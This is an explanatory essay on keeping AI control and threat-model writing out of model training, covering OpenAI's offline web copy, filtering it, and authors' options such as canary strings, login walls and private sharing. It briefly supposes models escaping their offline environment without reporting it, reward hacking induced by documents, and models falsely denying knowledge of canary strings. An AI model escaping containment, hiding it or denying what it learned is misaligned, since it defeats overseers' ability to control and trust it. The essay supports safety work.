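In October 2026 OpenAI said it would train its most advanced models without access to the live internet. It has built what it calls an "offline world", a stored and indexed copy of web pages. Models can still use this copy to learn to browse, search and operate applications, according to a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *After A String Of Rogue AI Incidents* (2026). The New Indian Express' *OpenAI to train AI models without internet access* reports that Anthropic has also begun restricting internet access for its newest models.

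OpenAI did this for containment, but the offline copy is also a second body of text that a developer could filter. Removing control papers from the pretraining data would achieve less if an agent later read them in the offline copy. Developers generally train agents on the actions they take, not on the pages they open. But if an agent summarises a paper and then succeeds at its task, the training may reinforce the summary.

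The offline copy should be easier to filter than a pretraining corpus. The developer can remove pages on a known list, then record which pages agents open and remove any it missed. It could also run the same reinforcement learning with and without the control papers and compare the resulting agents. That would be much cheaper than pretraining two models, but if the base model's pretraining data already included the papers, the comparison would show only the effect of further exposure.

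OpenAI also considers the live internet unnecessary for most evaluation, according to Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training*. So a developer could use a filtered offline copy of the web to test an agent's browsing without letting it read about the test. After release, an agent that browses the live web can look up what the filter removed, so the filter mainly protects training and testing.

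OpenAI relied on its most knowledgeable models to test whether a model could escape this offline environment. If those models were untrustworthy, they could have found a way out and not reported it, so the company also needs testers it didn't train.

### What authors can do

Authors can use the measures Millwood listed (canary strings, requests to crawlers and login requirements) without waiting for a developer to act. One proposal is for LessWrong to add a tick-box for these measures to its editor and offer it whenever a draft looks like something the author might not want models to learn.

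People disagree about whether developers honour requests to exclude documents from training data. One sceptic thinks developers basically ignore them, and worries that a tick-box for making such requests would lead authors to publish work they would otherwise keep private. The person who proposed the tick-box replied that many developers probably do try to exclude marked documents but sometimes fail, and that authors should mark only what they would have posted anyway. A marker also makes a document easier to remove later if a developer changes its mind.

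There is good evidence that some crawlers ignore requests to stay away from a site. The internet company Cloudflare reported complaints that the search company Perplexity was still getting content from sites that had made such requests. But this doesn't show what the largest AI developers do with canary strings, and authors have no reliable way to find out. A model may give a false denial when asked about a string it has learned, and it may have learned the string from a page that only discusses it.

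Requiring a login works better because it doesn't depend on whether the crawler follows the site's instructions. But it also hides the document from search engines and people who don't know it exists, and it can't stop a reader from copying the text elsewhere.

The most drastic option is to share new threat models privately with people who can act on them. One forum writer considered this after Hu and colleagues found that documents about reward hacking could induce it. The writer mostly decided against it, because researchers outside the main organisations would lose access to the latest ideas and public discussion would no longer correct those ideas. The writer thought privacy made sense for threats that are new, hard to think of, or especially terrible.

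The writer was calm partly because Hu and colleagues had used far more text than a few authors could publish about one threat. This is reassuring about what a model is inclined to do, but less so about what it knows, since one sentence is enough to state a precise fact about how a monitor fails.

Private sharing also doesn't help against a model that already has the knowledge, and it may leave fewer people able to recognise what such a model is doing. For most control research, it seems better to publish with a canary string and press developers to keep documents containing it out of training data.
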